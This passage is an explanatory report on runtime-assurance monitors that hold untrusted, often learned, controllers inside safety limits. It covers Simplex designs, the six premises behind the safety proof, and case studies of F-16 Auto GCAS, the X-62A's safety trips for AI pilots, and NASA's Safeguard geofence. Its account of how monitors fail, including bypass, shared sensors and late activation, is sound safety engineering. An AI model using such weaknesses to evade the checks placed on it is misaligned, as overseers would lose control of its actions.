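# Runtime monitors that keep autonomous agents out of forbidden regions

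## How a monitor can hold an untrusted controller inside limits

A runtime monitor checks a system's state or proposed actions while the system operates, and triggers an intervention before the system crosses a fixed limit. The limit marks the edge of a forbidden region, a set of states or actions that must never occur, whatever the main controller proposes. The region might be the airspace over an airport for a drone, the space around a person for a robot, or the commands that delete a database for a software agent. Engineers use the term runtime assurance for the wider practice of letting an untrusted controller run a system while monitoring it and overriding it when needed.

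The untrusted controller is now often a learned policy, a rule (usually a trained neural network) for choosing an agent's next action from what it observes. Nobody can check such a policy on every input. A grey camera image of only 100 by 100 pixels can take 256^10,000 different values, and testing covers almost none of them. Testing for long enough to show that dangerous failures are sufficiently rare is also impractical. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that designers in commercial aviation must account for any dangerous failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours (about 114,000 years).

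Formal verification proves a property for whole sets of inputs without checking each one, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes severe problems of scale and specification when engineers apply it directly to large general-purpose networks. The specification problem arises because a rule such as "do not hit the pedestrian" concerns objects and distances, while the network takes in pixels, and there is no definition of a pedestrian in pixels to use in a proof.

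Runtime assurance moves the safety argument to a component small enough to verify. Hobbs and colleagues stress that this verification gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. This is the main advantage for a policy that developers retrain every few weeks. The policy still needs scrutiny, according to both Hobbs and colleagues and Brat and Pai (2023), whose *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* is a set of NASA recommendations for civil aviation. One practical reason is that if the policy keeps heading for the forbidden region, the monitor will keep overriding it, and the system will be safe but do no useful work.

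### The Simplex architecture

The standard design comes from 1990s work on industrial control software. Lui Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, wanted factories to be able to change their control software without stopping. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995) describes a line manager who refused a proven process improvement because the last attempt to modify the control code had brought the process down. The usual protection, several computers that vote on each output, made upgrades no easier. In a group of three, two old computers outvote a single upgraded one, however good the upgrade, and two upgraded computers with the same bug outvote the old one.

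Sha and colleagues ran a trusted controller beside the new one and judged the new one by the state of the plant, not by whether the two controllers' outputs agreed. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control software and added any bugs they liked. They report that the changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it. Three years later, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a process that deposits thin films in chip-making.

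Sha calls this idea "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose a programmer has proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. The fast program runs first, behind an interface that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A quick pass then checks that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program overruns its time, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is always correct, even if the fast program is faulty.

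A controller's output is harder to judge correct or incorrect than a sorted list, so the Simplex monitor checks only whether a command leads to a state that the trusted controller can still handle. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example in service. Its complex normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the long-proven control laws of the 747, can handle.

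A Simplex system therefore has two controllers and a monitor. The primary controller, which is capable but unverified, normally controls the system. The backup controller is simpler and trusted, and can bring the system to a safe condition. The monitor switches control from the primary to the backup. One control cycle runs as follows.

1. Sensors deliver the current state: position, speed and whatever else the limit depends on.
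2. The primary controller proposes an action.
3. The monitor computes the state that the system would reach by the next check if it carried out that action.
4. The monitor tests whether the backup controller, starting from that predicted state, could still keep the system out of the forbidden region.
5. If it could, the proposed action goes to the motors unchanged. If it could not, the backup controller's action goes to the motors instead.

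*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a test of what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller ran from then on.

Designers must also decide when the primary controller gets control back. In an unlatched design, it regains control as soon as the test passes again, which can make the system switch rapidly between the two controllers near the limit. A latched design keeps the backup in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the system reaching a particular position, or a human operator giving approval.

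### The recoverable set

Step 4 depends on the recoverable set, which has to be worked out carefully. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it as a subset of the admissible states, which are those that break no safety rule. From any state in the recoverable set, the backup controller can keep the system in that set forever. Hobbs and colleagues, who call it the safe set, explain the difference with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because no driver or computer can stop the car in two feet.

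States like this one are outside the recoverable set but not yet in the forbidden region. A monitor has to act at the edge of the recoverable set, because once the system crosses it, no control action can keep the system out of the forbidden region.

The recoverable set depends on the backup controller as well as on the vehicle. Better brakes enlarge it, while an overly cautious backup shrinks it and leaves the primary controller less room to work in. For simple systems, engineers can write the set down as a formula in advance. This soon becomes intractable for complicated systems, so the monitor instead simulates the backup manoeuvre in every cycle. The simulation covers a limited time, so it has to end in a state where the system can stay indefinitely. A ground robot can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its backup might end in a holding circle. Hobbs and colleagues warn that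 the longer the simulated manoeuvre, the more noise and modelling errors distort the prediction.

### A robot and a wall

For example, a robot with a top speed of 2 m/s drives towards a wall. Its brakes slow it by 1 m/s every second, and the monitor checks it every 0.1 s. The backup controller only brakes.

A vehicle at speed v that brakes at rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Braking at 1 m/s², the robot needs 2.0 m to stop from 2 m/s and 0.5 m from 1 m/s. The recoverable set is therefore every combination of distance and speed in which the distance is at least v²/2. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same curve for a car and a wall.

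The monitor checks every 0.1 s, and the robot can travel 0.2 m between checks, so at full speed the monitor must act at 2.2 m. A robot 2.21 m away passes the check, is 2.01 m away at the next one, and can still stop. With the threshold at 2.0 m, the robot could pass a check at 2.01 m, start to brake at 1.81 m and hit the wall at about 0.6 m/s. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes it as common to shrink the recoverable set in this way, by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long one time step lasts.

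If the floor is wet from mopping, the brakes slow the robot at only 0.5 m/s², and its stopping distance from 2 m/s doubles to 4 m. If braking starts 2.0 m from the wall, the square of the speed on impact is 4 − 2 × 0.5 × 2.0 = 2, so the robot hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s. The monitor ran on time, measured the distance correctly and triggered the brakes at the point its designers had chosen, but they had assumed stronger braking than the wet floor allowed.

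### Why the method works, and what it assumes

The safety argument is a proof by induction. It assumes that the system starts in the recoverable set, R. At any check where the system is in R, the monitor passes the primary controller's action only if the predicted next state is also in R. If the monitor rejects the action, the backup acts, and the next state is in R by the definition of R. The system is therefore in R at every check. Because R contains no forbidden state, the system never enters the forbidden region.

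Almost nothing here concerns the primary controller. It may be well trained, badly trained or hostile. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, turned the argument into a general rule and proved it in PVS, software that checks proofs mechanically. The rule treats the untrusted controller as a black box and leaves an engineer three things to show:

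- the system starts safe;
- the untrusted controller, checked at the stated interval, keeps it safe and hands over in a condition the backup can handle;
- the backup keeps it safe from that condition onwards.

Slagel and colleagues still restrict the black box in their drone examples by assuming a maximum speed, just as the 0.2 m margin above depends on the robot not exceeding 2 m/s. Something other than the policy has to enforce that cap. For one drone that follows another, they could prove safety only if the interval between checks was no longer than the follower needs to brake from its highest speed to its lowest.

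The proof is only as good as its premises, and there are six that matter in practice.

- The model is correct. Hobbs and colleagues state plainly that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly. Engineers can allow for known ranges of error, and *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) lists Simplex variants for bounded uncertainty in the dynamics and for bounded network delay. For the robot this means assuming a wet floor always and acting at 4.2 m, which wastes about two metres on every dry day.
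- The sensing is accurate. If the robot's range sensor reads 0.3 m too long, braking may start as late as 1.7 m from the wall, and the robot hits it at about 0.8 m/s. Brat and Pai recommend a separate function to ensure that the monitor and the backup receive trusted inputs, and the right ones.
- The backup works. Brat and Pai ask engineers to verify it from any viable state in which the monitor might call on it. The original Simplex design, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes, protects only against faults in the complex controller. It offers nothing if the backup or the switching logic fails.
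- The checks come on time. One skipped check costs the robot the whole 0.2 m margin and brings back the 0.6 m/s collision. The 1995 design already allowed for a faulty program that hogs the processor: the operating system could give the safety software higher priority, or count the processor time that each program used.
- Nothing bypasses the monitor. This no-bypass condition requires that the untrusted controller can affect the world only through the monitor. Sha and colleagues built it in by routing an application's communications with the rest of the system through the safety unit. Sha later added that faults in the unverified software must not be able to corrupt the trusted part, which would amount to a bypass by another route.
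- Someone has drawn the forbidden region correctly. If the map lacks a wall, the robot drives into the wall and no check fails. Several regions together bring a further difficulty, since the manoeuvre that avoids one may enter another. Hobbs and colleagues give the case of an aircraft that faces the ground and a geofence (a boundary in geographic space) at once. A system that deals with the most critical threat first may clear the ground and cross the fence.

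Engineers can settle the premises about timing and bypass more fully in advance, because they control the computer and its wiring. The premises about the floor, the sensors' surroundings and the map depend on the physical environment, which can change after the proof is finished.

### Switching and filtering

A Simplex monitor replaces the primary controller's action. A safety filter modifies it, often by substituting the closest permitted action. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast the system may approach the boundary. A Simplex robot drives towards a wall at full speed and then brakes hard, while a filtered one slows down gradually. Hobbs and colleagues list this smoothness as an advantage of filters, since abrupt switching can wear out actuators, and the extra computation as a disadvantage. The term "safety filter" is used loosely, and *Safe Online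 Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) applies it to any mechanism that monitors a system and modifies its actions, which includes Simplex. The six premises apply to both designs, except that a filter without a separate backup controller relies on a permitted action always being available.

### Four places where conditions can shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system meets and those it was trained, modelled or verified for. Its effect on a monitored system depends on where it enters.

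A policy can fail when its inputs no longer resemble its training data. Monitors handle this case well because their safety proof doesn't depend on the policy's judgement. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a robot arm with two vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. The training demonstrations included obstacles, but never in the arm's way. The experimenters then put an obstacle directly in its path. Without a filter, the arm collided in all 80 runs. With one, it collided in none of 240 runs across all the training methods tested. Zero collisions in 240 runs is compatible with a true rate of about one in 80, so the result supports the mechanism but is little evidence that failures are as rare as aviation standards require.

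A change in the physical dynamics, such as a wet floor, a worn brake or a heavier load, breaks the monitor's guarantee. This can happen even when the policy behaves exactly as it did in training.

The sensing can shift too. Zheng and colleagues note that sensor noise, partial views and distribution shift all affect the description of the world that later components rely on. The danger is greatest when the monitor perceives the world through the same kind of learned component as the policy. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) observes that duplicating such components gives weak protection, because their faults are often correlated, and recommends different algorithms or different types of sensor. The filter in the robot-arm experiments faced this risk. It found the obstacle with a neural network, then wrapped an ellipsoid around the depth readings and kept the arm clear of the ellipsoid. The mathematics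 covers only the ellipsoid, so avoiding the obstacle also depends on the network detecting it correctly. It did so in these tests, even with obstacles of unfamiliar type, size and position.

Each time the monitor intervenes, it moves the system somewhere the policy would not have gone, possibly into states that the policy's training never covered. The system stays within the boundary if the monitor's assumptions hold, but the policy may no longer be able to finish its task. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, measured this effect. In simulated tasks with a moving object nearby, a filter based on control barrier functions pushed the arm off its path, and average task success was 4%. A monitor that only braked the arm along its intended path kept success at 69 to 72%, about the same as with the safety mechanism turned off (70%). On a real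 arm that sorted blocks beside a person, success was 43% with the filter and 80% with braking. Braking worked partly because the policy received no speed measurement, so a slowed arm produced inputs much like those in the demonstrations.

Braking along the planned path doesn't help a robot get past an obstacle that stays where it is. In Huang and colleagues' tests with such obstacles, a filtered arm trained on ordinary demonstrations completed only 5% of runs with one model and 40% with the other. When they replaced part of the training data with demonstrations that reached the same goal by different routes, without increasing the total amount, success rose to between 65 and 90%. The filter was still needed after this training. Without it, one of the retrained models collided in 20 to 35% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50 to 65% of runs with unfamiliar ones.

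## Monitors that take the controls of an F-16: ground-collision avoidance and the X-62A's safety trips

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software on the F-16 fighter that takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies a fixed recovery manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. It has the same parts as the Simplex robot that brakes before a wall. The ground is the forbidden region, the recovery manoeuvre is the backup controller, and the human pilot is the primary controller. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) classes Auto GCAS as runtime assurance and notes that it contains no machine learning. The X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, carries a different monitor, which has overseen learned policies in flight.

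The Air Force wanted Auto GCAS because its pilots kept flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Some of these pilots passed out in a hard turn; others lost track of which way was up or concentrated too long on a target.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). According to Hobbs and colleagues, the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The cockpit played a recorded altitude warning and then a command to pull up. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

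### How the system decides when to act

Auto GCAS gets the aircraft's position and motion from the existing navigation equipment, including GPS, so it needs no sensors of its own. It also carries a digital terrain map, which is a grid of ground heights. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a 2009 set of slides by Skoog, the project's manager at NASA, describes how the system uses this data.

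The software first scans part of the map around the aircraft's expected path. It groups the grid points into bands by their distance from the aircraft and keeps only the highest point in each band. The result is a single outline of the highest terrain ahead. This method is cautious because it treats a peak near the edge of the scanned area as if it stood directly in the aircraft's way.

The software then predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. The prediction has three parts:

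- a short delay, during which the aircraft carries on with its present motion;
- the manoeuvre itself, a roll until the wings are level and then a 5 g pull, simulated with a model of the autopilot;
- a straight climb away from the ground.

The software simulates a recovery maneuver in flight, accounting for the aircraft's weight, the equipment it carries and the thrust available. If the predicted path, with an allowance for errors, would pass too close to the terrain outline, the autopilot flies the maneuver. The software never computes the full set of states from which the aircraft could recover.

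The system also waits until the last moment, taking over only past the point at which a conscious pilot who understood the situation would already have reacted (Aviation Today, 2018). Skoog's team measured the remaining margin as "available reaction time", the number of seconds the recovery could be delayed and still clear the ground. Skoog prefers it to distance because it already accounts for dive angle, speed and the aircraft's performance. The jet in the 2016 dive lost at least 900 feet every second, so a margin of 1.5 seconds meant at least 1,350 feet of height. In a gentle descent at 50 feet per second, the same margin is 75 feet. Any fixed height would therefore be too low for the dive or far too high for the gentle descent.

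### Why preventing collisions ranks third

The designers of the ground-collision avoidance system ranked their requirements and put avoiding collisions last. *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article in the Air Force's magazine, gives the full list.

1. Do no harm. The system must not send the aircraft out of controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger.
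2. Do not interfere. It must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, attacks ground targets, dogfights or holds a close formation, and act only when a collision requires it.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

According to Skoog, this order emerged from 22 years of work on an earlier research F-16, with more than 40 evaluation pilots and over 2,500 automatic recoveries.

Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose. A monitor that intervened at a seemingly sensible distance from the ground would repeatedly force them into a 5 g climb during attacks, and an unexpected climb in close formation could cause a collision. Engineers call these needless activations "nuisance fly-ups". Pilots can override the system, and frequent nuisance fly-ups would give them a reason to turn it off.

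Acting late avoided most of this conflict. In Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, Skoog recalls pilots telling him, "Take me out of the loop." They reasoned that if they had only a split second left, they had obviously misunderstood the situation. The flight-control engineers were harder to persuade, because nobody had given software this authority before.

The ranking also determines what the system does under uncertainty. Skoog's first criterion permits a manoeuvre only if it is reasonably certain not to make matters worse, and the software checks its own data at several stages. If a check fails, the system does not intervene. This is a sensible default with a trained pilot in the seat, because the aircraft is no less safe than it would be without Auto GCAS. It would be harder to defend for an unverified learned policy, since the policy would stay in control whenever the monitor did not intervene.

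### The tests and the count of saves

The main test programme ended in 2010. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) reports 103 flights, over 141 flight hours and more than 1,600 automatic recoveries, or about one every five minutes of flight. Shapiro gives 1,670 recoveries without a failure, while another U.S. Air Force article gives more than 2,000 for the project.

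The test plan in Skoog's slides covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, dives as steep as 90 degrees, and inverted flight. Crews simulated every run beforehand. They started with at least four seconds of available reaction time and reduced it to three, two and then 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they grew uncomfortable. The team also measured how much error came from the navigation, the terrain map and the autopilot.

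Other flights tested for nuisance fly-ups, in which the system pulls up unnecessarily. On the last one, over Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada, a Lockheed engineer on board saw the jet kick up dirt from the desert floor without triggering the system. This result matters as much as the recoveries, because a monitor could also avoid the ground by pulling up all the time.

The 1,670 recoveries were not a random sample of dangerous situations, because the crews chose the conditions, simulated them first, and aimed at terrain they knew. If the sample had been random, a run without failures would put the true failure rate below about one in 560. The tests are good evidence that the prediction and the autopilot work across the range the crews flew, but weaker evidence about situations nobody thought to try.

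The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground. This is an estimate from before the system entered service, and the service record neither confirms nor refutes it. The figure goes back at least to Cragg's *Software proves effective in avoiding aircraft crashes* (2009), which took it from an interview Skoog gave in April 2009, the month before the project's test flights began, according to Skoog's slides.

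That record is mainly a count of saves, and the published counts differ. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated. An earlier Air Force Research Laboratory article listed 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Shapiro dates the fourth save to May 2016, when more than 600 F-16s had the software, and Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes two more, in January and July 2020.

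It is clearer in some of these cases than in others that the software saved the jet. When the only pilot is unconscious, only the software can pull up. Even so, Shapiro reports that the instructor in the 2016 incident could not tell at first whether the software or the student had recovered the jet, and learned which only from the cockpit recording. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the first save, in which a pilot was diving steeply to fire at a ground target and the software pulled up a split second before impact. Counting that as a save requires a judgement that the pilot would not have pulled up.

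In 2016 the Air Force estimated from past accident rates that the system would save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service life. Both current counts of pilots saved already exceed 10. The accident record may have understated the danger, or a few of the pilots counted might have survived without the system.

The larger gap is that the published counts of saves omit the hours flown by equipped aircraft, the number of those aircraft that hit the ground anyway, and the number of needless activations. The counts show that the monitor has prevented crashes in real service, several of them beyond reasonable doubt, but nobody can derive a success rate from them. Shapiro describes a similar omission in an earlier study of accident data. A version of the system worked by the early 1990s but stalled after the study seemed to count against it. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician,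 found the study unusable because it gave accidents without flying hours. With the hours added, the case for the system became clear.

### How an equipped aircraft can still crash

An F-16 with Auto GCAS can still hit the ground, because the system is not always allowed to act. Hobbs and colleagues list the conditions that inhibit a recovery: landing, aerial refuelling, low speed, a high angle of attack (the nose pitched so far above the direction of travel that the wing may lose lift), a failed subsystem, or a pilot who has switched the system off.

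Most of these exceptions follow from the ranking. A landing aircraft is supposed to approach the ground. At low speed or a high angle of attack, a hard pull could make the aircraft stall, which the first requirement forbids. The monitor therefore doesn't guard the forbidden region in some of the conditions where aircraft are vulnerable. A crash in one of those conditions wouldn't show an error in the trajectory calculation, because the monitor wouldn't have been allowed to act on it.

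Like any runtime monitor, the system can still fail if its assumptions are wrong. The terrain map must match the ground, because the system can't detect a tall structure that is missing from the map. The navigation system must locate the aircraft correctly. The engine must deliver the thrust that the model assumes, which is one reason the published claims concern undamaged aircraft. A pilot can also be dangerously disoriented well before the last possible moment for recovery, so the F-16 has a separate Pilot Activated Recovery System that lets the pilot request an automatic recovery.

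Installing the software also took time. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an F-16 pilot died in the same month as the first save, when the Air Force had just begun the installations.

### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 with computers that can make it handle like other aircraft, from a small Cessna to a 747. It belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California, which has used it for more than two decades to test unproven control software with a safety pilot on board. An upgrade in 2022 allowed it to run machine-learning agents.

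The upgrade did not change the aircraft's protection. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and passes control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, found the experience disconcerting because things still seem to be getting worse at first, and then slowly improve.

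*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), a study of a proposed flight test, gives examples of the kinds of limit involved, including airspeed, roll angle, angle of attack, g-load, and the position and speed of the control surfaces. Together the limits enclose a smaller range of flight than an F-16 can handle, and the margin gives the safety pilot room to recover. The trips are simpler than Auto GCAS because they don't need a map or a predicted path over it. In Simplex terms, the backup is partly automatic and partly human, and the switch is latched.

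The trips also reverse the priorities of Auto GCAS. The X-62A can cut off its primary controller early because a needless trip loses the team a test run, while a needless fly-up could ruin a pilot's mission.

The safety trips allowed the team to fly immature policies. James Valpiani, then head of the school, says in Prince's *The AI Test Force* that a learned algorithm can respond to the same request in two completely different ways and is hard for people to scrutinise. With the trips in place, Gray rated every flight test as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory says the design of the trips let engineers revise an agent after one flight and fly it again within hours, without raising airworthiness problems.

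In the system that Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues describe, the trips cover only the aircraft's own condition, not collision avoidance or the borders of the test range. An agent could fly smoothly into another aircraft without exceeding any of the limits they list. Protection against that danger had to come chiefly from the test rules, the build-up of the exercises and the people in both cockpits.

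### Learned agents in the air

The first 12 flights took place from 1 to 16 December 2022. Agents from two programmes controlled the aircraft against simulated opponents. The Air Force Research Laboratory's programme dealt with combat beyond visual range, while Air Combat Evolution, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, dealt with dogfighting. The 2022 flights totalled more than 17 hours, according to The Debrief's *DARPA's Groundbreaking "ACE" Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight*.

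The dogfighting agents had learned by trial and error in billions of simulated engagements, and they consistently beat human pilots in simulation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe. A winning agent might therefore have been relying on turns that would break a real jet. The team added the structural limits before the live flights. The trips monitor g-load and should have caught such a turn, but an agent that kept tripping them would have been of little use for testing.

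Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, said in a statement quoted by The Debrief that the 2022 flights had no major problems but showed "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He did not specify them. Such differences matter for the safety case because an agent can meet conditions in flight that its simulator modelled incorrectly, whereas the trips act on readings from the real aircraft.

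In September 2023 an agent flew the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot. The crews progressed from defensive to offensive manoeuvres and finally to nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart, which left a safety pilot very little time to notice and correct a mistake.

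Kohler counts 21 test flights in all, during which the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the 21 flights came before the dogfights, so the total may be higher. Valpiani said the agents broke none of the training rules, which set out safe and ethical conduct for human pilots. Kohler writes that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, and Hefron said the pilots had not needed to take control in the earlier flights either.

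These statements are weaker evidence about the monitor than they may seem, because the safety switch is the pilot's own means of disconnecting the agent and the automatic trips work separately from it. A flight with several trips could still count as one in which no pilot touched the switch. The Air Force has not published how often the trips fired, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agents stayed well inside the limits or kept running into them. It has also classified the results of the dogfights. Even if no pilot took over in any of the 21 flights, the true rate could still be about one takeover in every seven or eight flights.

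The flights do show that the Air Force could let unverified learned policies fly a fighter, revise them repeatedly and bring the aircraft back safely each time. It was confident enough to let its secretary, Frank Kendall, ride in the aircraft in May 2024 while an agent pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

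The flights continued with a campaign in February 2026 in which a Lockheed Martin agent practised evading missiles (Stickney, *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*). Two more campaigns followed in April, which Kohler describes for the Test Pilot School in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. In the first, HAVE HEAT, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the aircraft towards an airborne target. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, counts 27 intercepts in eight flights, and AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* identifies the target as a T-38 jet trainer. Live sensing gives a policy more ways to go wrong, because it now has to handle whatever the sensor picks up.

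The second campaign, HAVE HOLIDAYS, is more relevant to forbidden regions because its tests included "enhanced safety rules" that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users. These limits can be whatever a mission requires, unlike those the classic trips protect, which come from the aircraft's structure and aerodynamics. Kohler's account does not cover how the rules work or how often they intervened.

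### A hazard analysis of a learned wingman

The study by Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues shows what is needed to add position limits to the safety trips. They analysed a hypothetical flight test, "Have Leash", in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flies a wingman, an aircraft that joins another in formation. The test would use either the X-62A or a similarly equipped Learjet.

Their design has three layers. The first is a safety filter, which receives the network's command and, if it would lead to a collision or take the aircraft across a geofence, substitutes the closest safe command. The second is the set of safety trips, and the third is the safety pilot, who can take over at any time. The network's commands reach the aircraft only through the filter and then through a selector that the trips control, so the no-bypass condition holds by construction unless someone on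 board turns the filter off. Pilots later flew a filter of this kind on the X-62A in the 2024 flights reported in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026).

In Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, analysts examine the signals that pass between the parts of a system, including the people. They ask what would happen if each signal were missing, wrong for the situation, too early, too late, too long or too short. This can reveal ways an accident could happen even when every component works as designed.

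The analysts found that a filter cannot prevent a crossing if the crew switches it on when the aircraft is already too close to the geofence and heading for it. The design therefore needs a check at the start of a test that the wingman is far enough from both the geofence and the lead aircraft. This cockpit check enforces the first premise of the induction proof, that the system starts in the recoverable set. Changing the geofence in mid-flight raises the same problem, so the analysts allow it only while the safety pilot is flying.

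They also specify that if the filter cannot produce a safe command, it sends an error signal and the selector gives control to the pilot. Auto GCAS does not intervene in the same situation. The difference is reasonable because the Have Leash pilot, unlike the Auto GCAS pilot, is not already flying.

The shared source of information is a harder problem, because in the proposed design the network, the filter, the trip system and the crew all receive the same position reports. If GPS drops out or the lead aircraft transmits a wrong position, the filter may err along with the policy it is supposed to correct. The analysts call for both aircraft to check the reports for plausibility and to have a contingency plan. The safety pilot's eyesight is the independent check, so some of the softer rules matter more than they appear to. Within 500 feet, for example, the wingman should stay no higher than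 the lead so that the pilot can keep it in view. The filter does not enforce this rule. The network is supposed to learn it in training, and the pilot decides whether to step in when the network fails to follow it.

The analysts limit the tests to daytime flights in clear weather, with no hostile aircraft, above a minimum altitude that rules out hitting the terrain. The lead pilot flies a planned route. If anything unforeseen happens, the human pilots take control and end the test. People therefore do most of the detection of distribution shift, which is workable for an experiment but not for an aircraft without a crew.

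Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues leave open how far apart to set the filter's limits and the trips' limits. If the limits are close together, a filter that turns hard to stay inside a geofence may set off a trip for excessive g-load or roll, ending the test even though the filter was working correctly. A wider gap avoids this but leaves the policy less room to fly. They also leave the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms for the designers to set.

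## Geofences on drones: NASA's Safeguard and DJI's withdrawn no-fly zones

A monitor on a small drone can cut the motors and let the aircraft fall, which a monitor on a crewed F-16 cannot do. NASA's Safeguard, a small box attached to a drone, uses this option to keep the drone from crossing a geofence. *SAFEGUARD*, a 2017 progress report by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes the system as a Simplex architecture in which the drone's autopilot is the untrusted primary controller and the backup controller can be as simple as gravity. The drone maker DJI built a very different geofence into its consumer products, then withdrew its no-fly zones in the United States in January 2025.

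Dill, Young and Hayhurst introduced NASA's design in the 2016 paper *SAFEGUARD*. They assert that losing a drone is not in itself a catastrophe, because nobody is on board and the harm depends on what the drone hits. They also assert that if a drone reliably stays over land where it can do little damage, most of its parts can meet lower standards. Certifying every cheap autopilot to airliner standards would cost too much, so they propose certifying the geofence instead.

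### A separate box with its own sensors

Geofences on commercial drones usually run inside the autopilot and share its processor and position sensors. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues point out in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* that when such an autopilot fails, the geofence fails too. They cite an MQ-8 Fire Scout, a US Navy drone, that stopped responding to commands during a test in August 2010 and entered protected airspace around Washington. NASA's Safeguard has its own processor and position sensors, and in flight it needs no input from the rest of the drone.

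The Safeguard box has two output wires. One carries a warning, usually to the autopilot, which can then turn the drone back. The other carries a termination signal to a separate mechanism, such as an explosive cutter that severs the motors' power cable. Safeguard never inspects the autopilot's commands. It meets the no-bypass condition more crudely, by cutting power to the motors if the autopilot doesn't act on the warning.

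Both wires signal a violation when the box starts up, and they change only once Safeguard has confirmed that the drone is within its limits. The drone therefore cannot take off from a place where the safety argument fails. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a version that also ended the flight if either of two GPS sources failed or if their readings differed too much. This is the opposite of Auto GCAS's default, which relies on the pilot. A drone may have nobody in control, and if it falls onto empty ground, only the drone is lost.

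Safeguard represents each region as a polygon on the map with a floor and a ceiling. An operator can define one stay-in region per flight and many stay-out regions within it. Safeguard uses two methods to work out whether the drone is inside a polygon:

- Ray casting draws a straight line from the drone's position out to infinity and counts how often the line crosses the polygon's edges. An odd count means that the drone is inside, and an even count that it is outside.
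- The winding number is the number of times the polygon's boundary, traced once from start to finish, goes round the drone. If the number is zero, the drone is outside.

A programming error in one method need not affect the other, but both use the same position and map, so using both does not protect against errors in those inputs.

### Three nested boundaries

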